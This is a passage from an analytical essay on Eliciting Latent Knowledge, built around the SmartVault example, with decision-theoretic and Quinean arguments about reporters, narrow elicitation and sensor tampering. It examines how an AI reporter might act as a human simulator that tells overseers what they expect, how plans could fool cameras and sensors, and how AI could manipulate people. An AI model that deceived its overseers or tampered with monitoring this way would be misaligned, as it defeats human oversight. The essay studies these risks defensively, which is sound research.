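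An action is *dominated* if some other action does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated action. In scene A, running the plan is dominated across the three translations. In scene B, neither action is dominated, so the owner needs another criterion.

One option that Manski describes is *minimax regret*. The regret of an action in a given case is how much worse it does than the best action available in that case. The criterion selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. In scene B:

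- Halting has regrets of 0.58, 0.16 and 0, so its largest regret is 0.58.
- Running has regrets of 0, 0 and 5.30, so its largest regret is 5.30.

The owner should therefore halt. With these costs, the minimax-regret choice depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities, and the owner should halt whenever their sum exceeds 2/21, or about 0.095. So a single acceptable translation that gives a probability above 0.095 is enough to halt the plan, even if a hundred others give zero.

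The owner could instead give each translation a weight and average the probabilities. With equal weights, the average in scene B is 0.12, so the owner would also halt under this rule. But if one translation gave 0.30 and a hundred gave zero, the average would be about 0.003, and the owner would run the plan. It is also unclear what the weights would mean, since they can't be probabilities that each translation is the correct one if no translation is uniquely correct. They could reflect how well each translation has predicted what inspectors later found in the vault, but then the owner needs a record of inspections in similar scenes.

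Manski also considers a planner who can split a population between two treatments. Minimax regret then recommends splitting it. An owner of many vaults in the same state as scene B would halt the plan in about 90% of them, which lowers the largest regret from 0.58 to 0.52 per vault. The gain is small, and if the most suspicious translation is right, the owner has knowingly exposed a tenth of his vaults to a 30% risk of tampering.

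The owner may do better to abstain at first. Suppose he can put the plan on hold and have the equipment tested at a loss of 0.5 units, and that the test always reveals any tampering in time. The largest regret in scene B is then 0.58 for halting, 5.50 for running and 0.10 for inspecting, so he should inspect. In scene A he shouldn't inspect, because halting loses less than inspecting on every translation.

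However, a reporter that outputs "I don't know" protects nothing if the vault runs the plan in the meantime, so abstaining has to include holding the plan back. An inspection is also much less useful if the plan can fool the inspector as easily as the camera.

### The same idea in vagueness and in reward learning

Some philosophers of vagueness, called supervaluationists, use a similar test of agreement. They hold that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. For example, it is true that a man with no hair is bald, because he counts as bald wherever one draws the line.

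A compound sentence can pass this test even when its parts do not. Suppose one translation reports a fake diamond and a genuine camera feed, while another reports a genuine diamond and a screen in front of the lens. They disagree about whether the diamond is fake and whether the camera is blocked, but both imply that someone has tampered with the diamond or the camera, so the owner can halt the plan. Decision-invariance is a weaker requirement than supervaluationism's, since the translations in scene A support the same decision without agreeing on any probability.

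Machine learning research on *reward learning* has a more exact version of the idea. A reward learning algorithm uses human behaviour or judgments to infer a reward function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Usually many reward functions fit the data equally well. Following Manski's approach, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity does no harm if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged.

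Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This also applies to reporters, although Skalse and colleagues do not discuss them. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in the training scenes (f), but they lead the owner to different decisions in a new scene (g) after a perfect swap. Training data of that kind is therefore too ambiguous for the owner's intended use.

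Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small change in the environment can remove a guarantee. For example, an action might have two possible outcomes that are equally likely during training. One reward function gives 0 for both outcomes, and another gives +10 for the first and −10 for the second. Both average 0, so they fit equally well with any data that depends only on averages. If the first outcome has a 90% chance after deployment, the averages become 0 and 8. Skalse and colleagues show that when an action's consequences have changed, then for any average, some reward function that was indistinguishable from the true one in training gives the action that average. The result relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome as well as the action. The owner of the vault faces a similar change when he trains a reporter on a weak AI's plans and then uses it to judge a strong AI's plans.

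### Is it only a lack of certainty?

Some people think Quine's argument has almost no bearing on AI safety. The LessWrong forum post *Yet another way to think about the alignment problem* originally had a paragraph about it. A commenter couldn't see how the argument supported the post's next step, since it seemed to make no difference to anyone's outward behaviour. The writer agreed that it had "no tangible relationship to the alignment problem", except to confirm that we can never be 100% certain an AI is safe, which was obvious anyway. He compared it to the impossibility of disproving solipsism, and removed the paragraph.

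This overstates the problem posed by Quine's proxy functions, which don't make the owner less certain about anything he would ask, but understates the problem posed by sentence-level indeterminacy. Doubts about whether the outside world exists apply equally to every plan, so they give no reason to prefer one plan to another. A disagreement between translations might affect only some plans, and in scene B it determines whether the owner should run one. The commenter's point about behaviour is also weaker here, because the choice of reporter can change what the owner does, whereas Quine's rival manuals make no difference to what the speakers do.

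### Which translations are acceptable?

The calculations above take the set of acceptable translations as given. Manski notes that decision theory likewise starts from a list of possible states of the world and doesn't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. He would have society specify the values and researchers specify the list. For the vault, the owner would set the costs of 1 and 20, and the developers would decide which translations to accept, a choice that can determine the outcome.

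Matching the human answers in training can't be the only test of a translation, because the human simulator, which predicts what a human would answer, also passes it. The simulator and an accurate translation then disagree when the human would be wrong, which is when we need them to agree.

A very suspicious reporter passes as well. Imagine one that answers correctly in scenes like those in training and reports a 99% chance of tampering in every other scene. It matches all the labels. Now consider two new scenes, a perfect swap and an unusual but harmless plan. Suppose that the human simulator gives a 1% chance of tampering in both, while the direct translator gives 95% for the swap and 1% for the harmless plan. Using minimax regret with the same costs as before, and with no option to inspect, the owner would act as follows:

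| Accepted reporters | Perfect swap | Harmless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator only | Run (wrong) | Run |
| Direct translator only | Halt | Run |
| Human simulator and direct translator | Halt | Run |
| Both of these and the suspicious reporter | Halt | Halt (wrong) |

With the human simulator and the direct translator together, the owner makes the right choice in both scenes without knowing which of the two is honest. This is the best case for the pragmatist, because the owner needs neither a unique translation nor a way to recognise the direct translator. But the set must include a direct translator and exclude reporters that raise an alarm about everything new. Agreement among reporters isn't enough, since a hundred human simulators would all report that the swap was safe.

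Ensuring that the set includes a direct translator is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered proposals to train many reporters, each with access to a random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts would contain enough information to translate honestly but too little to simulate a human. ARC's counterexample is a predictor in which simulating a human takes much less information than translating does. Almost any part large enough for honest translation would then also be large enough for simulation, so training might produce only human simulators.

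Developers could try to exclude human simulators with further constraints. One proposal would penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief hides his theft by putting a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. He takes a second to put it up on his first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. Once he can put it up between two frames, the human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "there", though almost nothing about the theft has changed. The direct translator still answers "gone".

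However, developers have to measure small changes in the predictor's state, not in the world. ARC points out that a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them would barely change the state but would reverse that sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly. The constraint could then rule out the direct translator but not the human simulator.

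Requiring a reporter's answers to be consistent with one another also has limits. ARC notes that when tampering is plausible, people's observations leave many details open, including whether any tampering took place. A reporter could therefore answer consistently while claiming either that tampering occurred or that it did not.

Manski's *Law of Decreasing Credibility* describes the trade-off in which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. We can apply his treatment of missing data to the vault. Suppose people can label 90% of scenes and find tampering in 10% of those. The overall rate of tampering is then between 9% and 19%, because tampering might have occurred in none of the unlabelled scenes or in all of them. Getting a single figure of 10% requires assuming that the unlabelled scenes are like the labelled ones. That assumption is hard to defend if people can't label those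 scenes because any tampering in them would be too clever to spot.

Developers who impose only the constraints they are sure of may make the opposite mistake. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of statistical decision theory, describes a problem in which minimax regret follows the data when ambiguity is small, partly randomises when it is larger, and ignores the data when it is severe. Something similar happens in the vault if the accepted set always includes a reporter as suspicious as the one in the table. The rule then halts every new plan whatever the predictor has inferred, and the owner gets a false alarm whenever a plan is harmless.

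## Restricting the questions to unambiguous ones

Developers can also reduce disagreement between acceptable translations by asking only unambiguous questions. Two translations might disagree about whether a recut diamond is still the same diamond, yet agree about whether someone has put a screen in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues build this kind of restriction into their version of ELK. In *narrow elicitation*, people want answers only to questions that already mean something to them, and only when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The model doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle how a word applies in odd cases. Important things may happen that humans can't understand and so can't ask about.

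### An answer the model doesn't know to be worse

The formal statement of the problem starts with an ordinary model trained to do some job, such as forecasting video. Developers must supply a modified version that can also answer questions in natural language, without using much more computation to train it. The modified model must run about as fast as the original and do the original job about as well when nobody asks it a question. Most importantly, when someone does ask one, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

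This condition only rules out answers, and more than one answer can pass it. Suppose a thief prises the diamond out of its gold setting and leaves the setting on the pedestal. One translation counts the setting as part of the diamond and reports "Most of the diamond is gone". Another counts only the stone and reports "The diamond is gone". If nothing in the predictor favours either definition of "the diamond", it doesn't unambiguously know that either answer is worse, so both translations pass. A reporter that answered "The diamond is on the pedestal, untouched" would fail. One can infer from the wording that success doesn't depend on there being a single "correct" reporter. The condition would force all successful translations to agree only if exactly one answer to each question passed.

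Christiano and colleagues suggest using a similar comparison to score answers in training. The developers generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and ask a person to compare the two. The reporter gets a penalty of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. This removes one advantage of the human simulator, because a reporter no longer gains anything by copying the labellers' arbitrary habits, such as whether they write "gone" or "stolen".

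The rule has trouble with probabilities. If the diamond stays where it is, a 10% forecast that it would stay isn't unambiguously worse than a 90% forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. To fix this, the predictor can draw one specific version of events at random from its distribution over possible outcomes. In that version the diamond is either there or not, so the reporter can answer plainly, and averaging its answers over many draws gives a probability.

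A bigger difficulty is that the training rule depends on what a person judges to be worse, not on what the model knows to be worse, as the success condition does. The rule therefore doesn't penalize the human simulator's answer after a perfect swap, though that answer may well fail the success condition. The condition describes the goal but doesn't give developers a way to train towards it.

### What it takes to "know"

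The restricted problem depends on what it means for a model to "know" an answer. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of "know" until someone solves the problem. Instead they list seven features that together strongly suggest a model knew some other answer was better than the one it gave. For example, suppose a thief takes the diamond and sets up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts the picture, but the reporter answers "No" to "Is there a screen in front of the camera?"

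| Feature | In the screen example |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both here and in the training examples | A screen either covers the lens or doesn't |
| The two answers are very different | One is "yes" and the other is "no" |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | Anyone who walked in would see the screen, and people know what a screen does to a camera's view |
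| The model understands how people use the relevant words | It can predict what people would say about screens, and it would answer correctly where people could check, if that lowered its loss (its error score in training) |
| The thing matters to the model's training objective | The best forecast of the video depends on whether there is a screen |
| Some feature of the computation reliably tracks the thing, and the model gets a lower loss because of it | Part of the predictor's state changes when there is a screen, and this improves its forecasts |
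| In this particular case, the same feature gives the model a lower loss than it would have had if the reporter's answer had been right | Without the screen, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have been wrong |

The features are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and they may not be sufficient. Christiano and colleagues can imagine a case that has all seven features but where people would still feel that the model didn't really know. People would then have to debate whether it did, because human judgment is the final test for now. The list is for checking training methods. A method fails if someone can describe a case that clearly has all seven features and in which the method produces the wrong answer.

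By that standard, every method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew. They therefore advise researchers to set aside borderline cases until some method works on the clear ones. They write that the field will have made significant progress once people have to argue about whether a model "really knew". Likewise, a sceptic's argument that ELK is impossible doesn't prove much if it relies on a case where it is unclear whether the model knows anything.

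The sixth feature resembles the causal principle that could connect a predictor's internal states with meaning, but it requires only *some* feature of the computation. If a predictor made of tangled correlations contains a dozen overlapping sets of variables that all track the screen, any of them meets the requirement, and nobody has to decide which one is the predictor's real concept of a screen. This reading, again inferred from the wording, makes the list easier to defend against Quine than a definition of knowledge that required a single correct translation.

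The seventh feature also has a drawback. Suppose the film plays regardless of what happens behind the screen, and the owner asks, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" The diamond has gone, but the camera would have shown the same picture if the diamond had stayed, so the forecast would have been just as good either way. The list therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictor knows the diamond has gone, even though it clearly knows about the screen.

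### Asking why things look normal

When people watch a video of a future in which everyone seems safe, they have a simple story in mind, in which the AI met people's needs, people went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish this story from others in which the video would look the same. The recording might come from somewhere other than the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The people on screen might be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

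In each of these alternatives, things look normal only because someone has done extra work. A moving picture in front of the camera could show almost anything, so it will show people going about their business only if someone has deliberately made it do so. The reporter only has to tell people whether the ordinary story is true, not which alternative is true or how the trick works. If the right explanation involves technology that people have never heard of, "it happened by chance" is a good enough answer, because people still learn that the ordinary story is false.

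The same idea lets the reporter avoid some old puzzles about identity. Imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, while the people who oversee it think in terms of lasting solid objects. Someone asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The reporter should answer yes, even if the AI's own description contains no lasting chair, since in the person's picture of the world, the chair looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06 because it is the same chair.

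Now suppose that at 7:05 someone secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike. It would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It would also be false if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People could argue about whether the result was still the same chair, but they would readily agree that something had happened to it. The ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over many years, looks the same because they tend to choose similar planks. The reporter has to get that explanation right, but it doesn't have to settle whether it is the same ship.

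A hypothetical case involving tiny machines in people's neurons shows how far the restriction goes. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because machines in his brain altered the electrical field around a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation, since people have no better explanation of such choices and already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as noise.

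Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for that, which is that he learned the answer, remembers it and is inclined to be honest. If someone has replaced the relevant part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, then "because he learned it in school" is unambiguously wrong. So the reporter has to detect the machine only when it takes over behavior that people already have an explanation for.

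In the next case, the human concept is faulty. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues would never count a mistake about miasma against a training method, because the concept is too loose to support unambiguous statements. They still think that if ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is people's only explanation for such clusters of illness, the reporter should ideally say that miasma was present. If a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should ideally say that miasma was not the cause, even though the pattern of illness looks the same.

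This is close to the kind of choice Quine described. Another translator could reasonably report that there was no miasma at either party, because there is no such thing. The two translations give opposite answers about the first party, and no experiment on the predictor would show which is correct. But the translation Christiano and colleagues prefer is more useful, because it distinguishes an outbreak of flu from a mass poisoning, which people need to know before deciding whether to look for a murderer. The second translator could provide the same information if someone asked whether the guests had fallen ill in the usual way.

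A manufactured strawberry requires a longer chain of questions. If someone asks an AI to create a strawberry from scratch, it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. The reporter doesn't have to decide, because people can instead ask how the object came to look like a strawberry. If the answer is that someone picked it from a strawberry plant, they can ask where the plant came from, since the AI might have made that too. They can continue back through seeds and earlier plants until they reach one that was growing before the AI did anything unusual. For a strawberry made from scratch, the chain breaks almost immediately, and the best explanation in human terms may be that its atoms came together by chance or that something happened that humans can't understand.

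This differs from training a classifier to recognise strawberry-like arrangements of atoms, and it can give a different result. Most people would call a laboratory-grown diamond real, but it doesn't have the history of a mined one. The owner of the vault would want an alarm if a laboratory-grown diamond replaced the original, while a manufacturer of drill bits wouldn't care. So the people asking have to decide which history they want before they can treat an unusual one as bad news.

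Each of these cases replaces a question about what something is with a question about why it looks the way it does. A follower of Quine could object that this only moves the problem to another word. Quine's linguist couldn't work out what "gavagai" applied to without first translating "is the same as", and a developer who asks for reasons similarly needs a translation of "because".

However, a claim about why a chair looks the same has consequences that a claim that it is the same chair may lack. If the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, a scratch that someone made at 7:04 will still be there at 7:06. If someone has swapped in a lookalike from a shop, the scratch will probably be missing. Developers can use the predictor to forecast scratches, weights and fingerprints, and reject translations of "because" that don't fit the forecasts. A forger could copy the scratch,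 but then the copying would be part of the reason the chair looks the same. This argument makes it more plausible that asking about reasons instead of identity works, but doesn't prove that it always does. Some critics also doubt that "the normal reason" is much clearer than "the same chair".

### Leaving the hard questions until later

Protecting a diamond requires asking only a few simple questions. A powerful AI that helped to run a society would face much harder questions, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value, which people may not yet have the concepts to answer. Narrow elicitation doesn't cover these questions or the one people would most like to ask about a plan, which is how good its consequences would be.

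Christiano and colleagues argue that people may not need those answers yet. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, their future selves can deal with the hard questions. In the meantime, most of what people need to know is mundane, such as whether a factory that an AI is building will make weapons to kill them. They can ask this without a theory of value. Borderline cases shouldn't matter much either, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

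The last step needs some care. Narrow elicitation puts no requirement on answers in ambiguous cases, so a reporter could meet it and still answer "Yes, they're alive" about a future in which that is unclear. A search procedure that tries millions of plans might find many such futures, especially if they were easier to bring about than good ones. The owner would have to do one of two things:

- train the reporter to recognise when an answer is unclear, and reject plans that lead to such cases;
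- ask how people came to be in that state, in the hope that this has a clear answer even if "Are they alive?" does not.

With either safeguard, rival translations that differ only over the unclear cases would lead the owner to reject the same plans, so the result would be decision-invariant. But the owner couldn't reject every future that contained an unclear case, because any large hospital has a few patients who are hard to classify as alive or dead.

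Christiano and colleagues also sketch how narrow answers could guide an AI's choices about the distant future. Suppose the AI is comparing many possible actions, each of which leads to a different future. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. A person asks narrow questions about what would happen to her over the next day in each future. She then picks the future person whose decisions she would most trust. This will usually be some version of herself tomorrow, but it could be someone wiser.
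2. That future person picks a successor in the same way. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom she would choose.
3. The successor picks another successor, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

For example, the AI might be considering whether to lock a door, where the person will get her dinner only if it does. Other things being equal, she will prefer to delegate to the version of herself who has eaten. She doesn't try to work out how locking the door affects the next thousand years. The people at the far end of the chain are supposed to know enough to judge that, because each person before them chose someone a little better placed to decide.

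The scheme makes some large assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources on their behalf. People must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what is good. Both the AI and the people must be able to reason sensibly about the arrangement. But the AI doesn't have to predict in detail what people will think centuries from now. It can protect them, build up influence useful for many purposes, and let them decide later how to use it.

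Small mistakes at each step could add up until the chain leads to a terrible outcome. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and they hope that the resulting chain of selves will end up with good opinions. The reply is partly right, but in ordinary life each person in the chain exists and makes her own choices, whereas in the scheme most of the choices are an AI's predictions, and errors in those predictions are another source of drift.

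The scheme also has technical gaps. Actions have uncertain outcomes, so people would have to choose between probability distributions over successors. A successor may also wish that the AI had done something different earlier. And the AI would have to answer conditional questions, such as what someone would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. The scheme shows how narrow answers might be enough, but it doesn't establish that they are.

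*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a 2022 forum post, raises a related puzzle about where knowledge of human values would come from. Suppose developers could map a model's concepts onto human ones using only people's answers to objective questions. If a successful mapping required an understanding of human values, the training answers couldn't have provided it, because the developers deliberately left values out. A commenter suggested that this understanding came from the assumption that there was a true boundary between right and wrong answers for the method to find.

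That puzzle is serious if the reporter itself has to judge what is good. In the delegation scheme, the reporter provides facts about who has eaten and who is hurt, and people provide the values when they choose between successors. After the first choice, though, the AI is predicting what people would choose, so the information about values has to come from its model of people, not from the narrow questions.

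### Manipulation that looks like chance

People can tell whether they have eaten or been shot, but they may not notice that someone has manipulated them. A clever acquaintance might talk them into a position they wouldn't endorse if they understood how he had done it. A virus might slowly change their values without causing any symptoms. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that harms like these generally fall outside narrow elicitation. A reporter that meets their standard can distinguish "these people are dead and the video is fake" from "these people are safe, for reasons you don't understand". But it can't distinguish random events from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, because it may answer "chance" in both cases.

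This is a problem because machines that can make Bob say 7 when he picks a random number may also be able to influence which job he takes or whom he trusts. The reporter doesn't have to mention the machines as long as people would have attributed each event to chance anyway.

A more ambitious reporter might reveal such influences, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the approaches they explored could produce one. They propose to avoid manipulation without having to detect it. They start from the claim that manipulation is rare unless someone carefully chooses actions to cause it. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world makes a ten-second advert. Five years after watching it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them, though nothing that happened to him in those years looks wrong.

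But before he saw the advert, he would have been equally happy to watch many others. Suppose there are 1,000 adverts he could have watched, and only the one he actually saw would make him love paperclips, while the other 999 would leave him disliking the idea of a world full of them. An AI that consulted only the version of him who saw the real advert would conclude that it should help to make paperclips. If it gave equal weight to all 1,000 versions, it would conclude that it shouldn't, and nobody would need to know how the advert worked or even that it was manipulative.

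For this to work, the AI must be able to predict what would have happened if other people had acted differently, including any marketers trying to outwit it. Christiano and colleagues think this problem may remain unsolved even after someone solves narrow ELK. The AI might also manipulate people itself, since it may be easier to make them satisfied with a bad outcome than to achieve a good one. To prevent this, the researchers suggest having people in one possible future judge a different future. The AI then gains nothing by making the people in a future easy to please, because those people don't judge that future.

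Averaging can also give the wrong result when normal conditions are rare among the cases considered. Suppose that people slowly lose their minds in most possible atmospheres but stay sane in the one they evolved to breathe. If an AI considered 1,000 atmospheres and people went mad in 950 of them, the average would favour the opinions of the mad. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favour of conditions like those that people are adapted to. That seems sensible, but it requires the AI to judge which changes to people's surroundings matter, and the reporter's narrow answers don't contain that information.

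The claim that narrow answers are enough for safety is much better supported for hidden disasters than for slow manipulation. Narrow answers would reveal disasters that someone has hidden behind a normal-looking scene, provided the model knows about them. Protection against slow manipulation depends on a further proposal, which Christiano and colleagues call their best guess and haven't worked out formally.

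### When the predictor stops tracking the diamond

The condition that the model must know about the disaster can also cause problems. Some researchers have argued that even a perfect direct translator might give the owner the wrong answer about his diamond. Suppose a plan permanently feeds every sensor the readings it would have produced if the vault had done nothing. From then on, the real diamond no longer affects the sensor readings, so a predictor can save computation by not tracking it. The predictor might even reuse the real diamond's variable to represent the simulated one.

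A direct translator that kept converting this variable into human terms would answer "Yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" for every such plan, including those in which a thief steals the diamond. On a literal reading, this doesn't violate the success condition, because the predictor no longer works out where the diamond is and so doesn't know that "yes" is worse than "no". The owner could therefore lose his diamond even if the developers solved ELK as stated.

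He would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether there is a screen in front of the camera or whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor can safely ignore the real diamond only if it has worked out that the readings are fake and will stay fake, so it knows the answer to a question about tampering. Similarly, the screen example had all seven features on the list, while the question about the diamond lacked one.

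The researchers who raise this objection worry that the problem will come back in other forms. Suppose a plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what this AI will do, but it predicts with confidence that the sensors will go on showing a diamond. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict Carlsen's moves but can predict that Carlsen will win. The predictor may never determine whether the new AI will tamper with anything, so the owner would have to ask instead whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Some question would reveal the danger each time, but these questions get further from the one the owner started with, and it is unclear how many he would need.

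Defenders of ELK reply that it is meant only to elicit what the model knows, and that a model can't use a fact it doesn't know to plan a betrayal. This is reassuring if the same system makes the plans and predicts their results, but in the original SmartVault the two jobs are separate. A capable planner may know why a plan works when the predictor doesn't, much as a student who copies an essay knows where it came from while the teacher may be unable to tell from the text.

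Developers could deal with this by having the planner and the predictor share most of their computation and giving the reporter access to all of it. The examples then become much weaker, because the reporter can use whatever the planner knew when it chose the plan. But the formal statement of ELK doesn't require developers to build the system this way. If they don't, the owner has to rely on asking about tampering and about anything a plan creates that might tamper later.

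## Whether sensor tampering is a clear-cut matter

An owner who can't rely on asking about his diamond can still ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. Christiano and colleagues think facts about tampering are easy to talk about and "not philosophically fraught", since people understand what it means for a camera to show what is happening in a room. The question is also about the outside world, not about what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

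If they are right, the pragmatist has at least one question with the same answer under every acceptable translation. This is plausible for crude tampering, but less so the more the interference resembles ordinary engineering.

### Five changes to the vault

Suppose a thief plays yesterday's recording into the camera's cable. The picture no longer depends on what is in the room, so it would show a diamond whether or not there was one. Anyone who knew this would readily call it tampering.

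A fake diamond deceives the owner just as well, even though the camera works perfectly and accurately shows the glass object on the pedestal. If the owner asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the right answer is "no". To learn about the fake, he has to ask about tampering in a broader sense, which includes arranging the scene in front of the camera to mislead him. Christiano and colleagues also have a broad sense in mind. Their list of ways a picture can mislead includes failed photodetectors as well as hired actors, so they care about any break in the normal path from the world to the screen, whether or not anyone intended it.

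Now suppose the vault installs software to clean up dim pictures, as many ordinary cameras do. Software that has learned from thousands of pictures of this pedestal might draw a diamond in a frame that is too dark to show one. If it would do this on an empty pedestal once in a million frames, the owner has a good camera, but if it would do so in nine frames out of ten, he has something close to the looped recording. At some rates in between, two sensible translators could disagree about whether the camera is working.

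Recalibration is an even harder case. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond should read 20 grams but drifts over the year until it reads 23, and the vault subtracts 3 to correct it. In another vault with the same drift, a thief has taken the diamond, so the plate reads 3 and the vault adds 17. Both displays now show 20 grams. Each vault changed only one number, but the first change corrected the drift and the second concealed a theft.

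Finally, suppose an AI rebuilds the whole vault. It removes the camera and the pedestal, seals the diamond inside a block of opaque machinery, and makes the screen show a diamond on a pedestal whenever a thousand instruments all indicate that the diamond is safe. This picture may be more reliable than the old one. One translator could output that the camera is working, because the screen shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is safe, while another could output that it isn't, because the scene on the screen doesn't exist.

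### What a sensor is for

Whether a change to a sensor counts as tampering depends partly on what people use the sensor for. Defining a working sensor as one whose reading depends on the thing it measures rules out the looped video, but not the plate in the robbed vault, which still responds to weight. If someone put the diamond back, the display would jump from 20 grams to 40. But the owner takes "20 grams" as a sign that the diamond is there, and the reading no longer indicates that.

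People can use the same sensor for different purposes. A film crew that rented the vault might want a glass diamond on the pedestal and wouldn't call it tampering. Two translations could therefore agree on every physical detail the predictor has worked out and still disagree about tampering, because they assume different purposes.

This need not worry the pragmatist much, since the owner knows his purpose and can put it into the question. Instead of asking about "tampering", he can ask, "Would the display look like this if the diamond were missing?" The answer is yes for the looped video and the plate in the robbed vault, and almost always no for good picture-cleaning software. In the rebuilt vault, this question has a clear answer even though "Is the camera working?" does not.

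The owner has to add to the new question the condition that nobody has arranged anything to hide the loss, because a diamond can go missing in many ways and a skilled enough thief could leave a perfect fake in any vault, even one that nobody has touched. Adding this condition brings back some of the vagueness he was trying to avoid.

It can also be unclear where a sensor ends. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano considers defining a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre. A successful robot rebellion could then erase any evidence the cameras had recorded, so better cameras would not help. In practice, he expects deeper forms of underdetermination than how to define a sensor. If the lens, the cable and the stored file always agree during training, the training data can't determine which of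 them a predictor's forecasts are about.

### Misleading evidence and unsettled questions

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, drew a related distinction in the comments under ARC's announcement of the ELK report. He separated situations where people's observations mislead them from situations where the state of the world doesn't settle the question. The looped video misleads the owner about a question that has an answer. In the rebuilt vault, someone could know the position of every atom and still not know whether to say the camera works.

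Cotra, Christiano and Xu replied that only misleading observations are in scope, which fits their restriction to narrow elicitation. They also argue in the report that researchers should start with this narrow problem whether or not safety requires solving a more ambitious one.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that human concepts contain hidden detail, and that a system searching for good-looking outcomes will find the cases where that detail matters. For example, when the owner says that his diamond is "safe", he also assumes that he can get it out of the vault and that nobody has hollowed it out to hide a transmitter. He has never listed these conditions because they have always held together in the vaults he knows. A search doesn't have to be malicious to find strange plans that meet some of these conditions and violate others, since selecting plans for high scores is enough.

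### Why search makes rare cases common

Steiner's objection undermines a natural defence of the pragmatic view, namely that unclear cases are too rare to matter. Even if they are rare among plans drawn at random, they may be common among the plans that a search selects.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that one random plan in 10,000 clearly protects the diamond, and one in a million looks good but leaves it unclear whether the diamond is safe. About 1% of the good-looking plans are then unclear. Now suppose the owner wants the display to look perfect for a century. Vaults get dusty and cameras fail, so suppose that only one in 100,000 of the clearly good plans can meet this requirement. Suppose half of the unclear plans can, because in many of them software draws the picture. Among the plans that pass, the unclear ones outnumber the clearly good ones by 500 to 1.

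The effect depends on what the search rewards. If the extra requirement were equally hard to meet with clear and unclear plans, the unclear share would stay at 1% however long the search went on. The share rises when unclear plans can more easily be made to look good, which is likely when people score plans by looking at a screen.

Christiano and colleagues argue similarly that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone selects actions to cause it. In the vault, the owner's own search may select such actions. So to test whether translations agree, the pragmatist has to check the plans the search recommends, not only typical scenes.

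### Treating "unclear" as an alarm

Following Christiano and colleagues, a defender of narrow questions can reply that the reporter doesn't have to resolve unclear cases, because the owner can reject any plan for which the reporter answers "unclear". He could also reject any plan on which acceptable translations disagree. He could then decline to rebuild the vault without having to decide whether the rebuilt vault has a working camera.

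This is a good reply when a more ordinary plan is available. If the AI could have protected the diamond without touching the pressure plate, the owner loses little by rejecting a plan that recalibrates it. Christiano similarly suggests that people need only decide whether recorded evidence might be the result of tampering, and that they can apply a very conservative standard by looking for anything "avoidably funny". They don't need sensors that can prove a rebellion is happening.

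The rule does more harm when the oddity is hard to avoid. Plates drift and soon become useless if the vault never recalibrates them. If a robber is already in the building with a tool that nobody has seen before, the only good defence may be equally unfamiliar, and rejecting it means losing the diamond. One suspicious translation would rule out that defence, as it often did under minimax regret.

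Using the alarm to reject unclear plans also pushes the search towards plans that the reporter rates as just clear enough to pass. This does no harm if the owner sets the threshold strictly enough that plans that barely pass are still plainly safe. But a stricter threshold also rejects more harmless plans.

The alarm also works only if the reporter is honest. A human simulator would answer "unclear" only when a person watching the screen would be unsure. In the rebuilt vault, the person sees a diamond on a pedestal and has no doubts, so the simulator reports that everything is fine.

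### Asking for the normal reason

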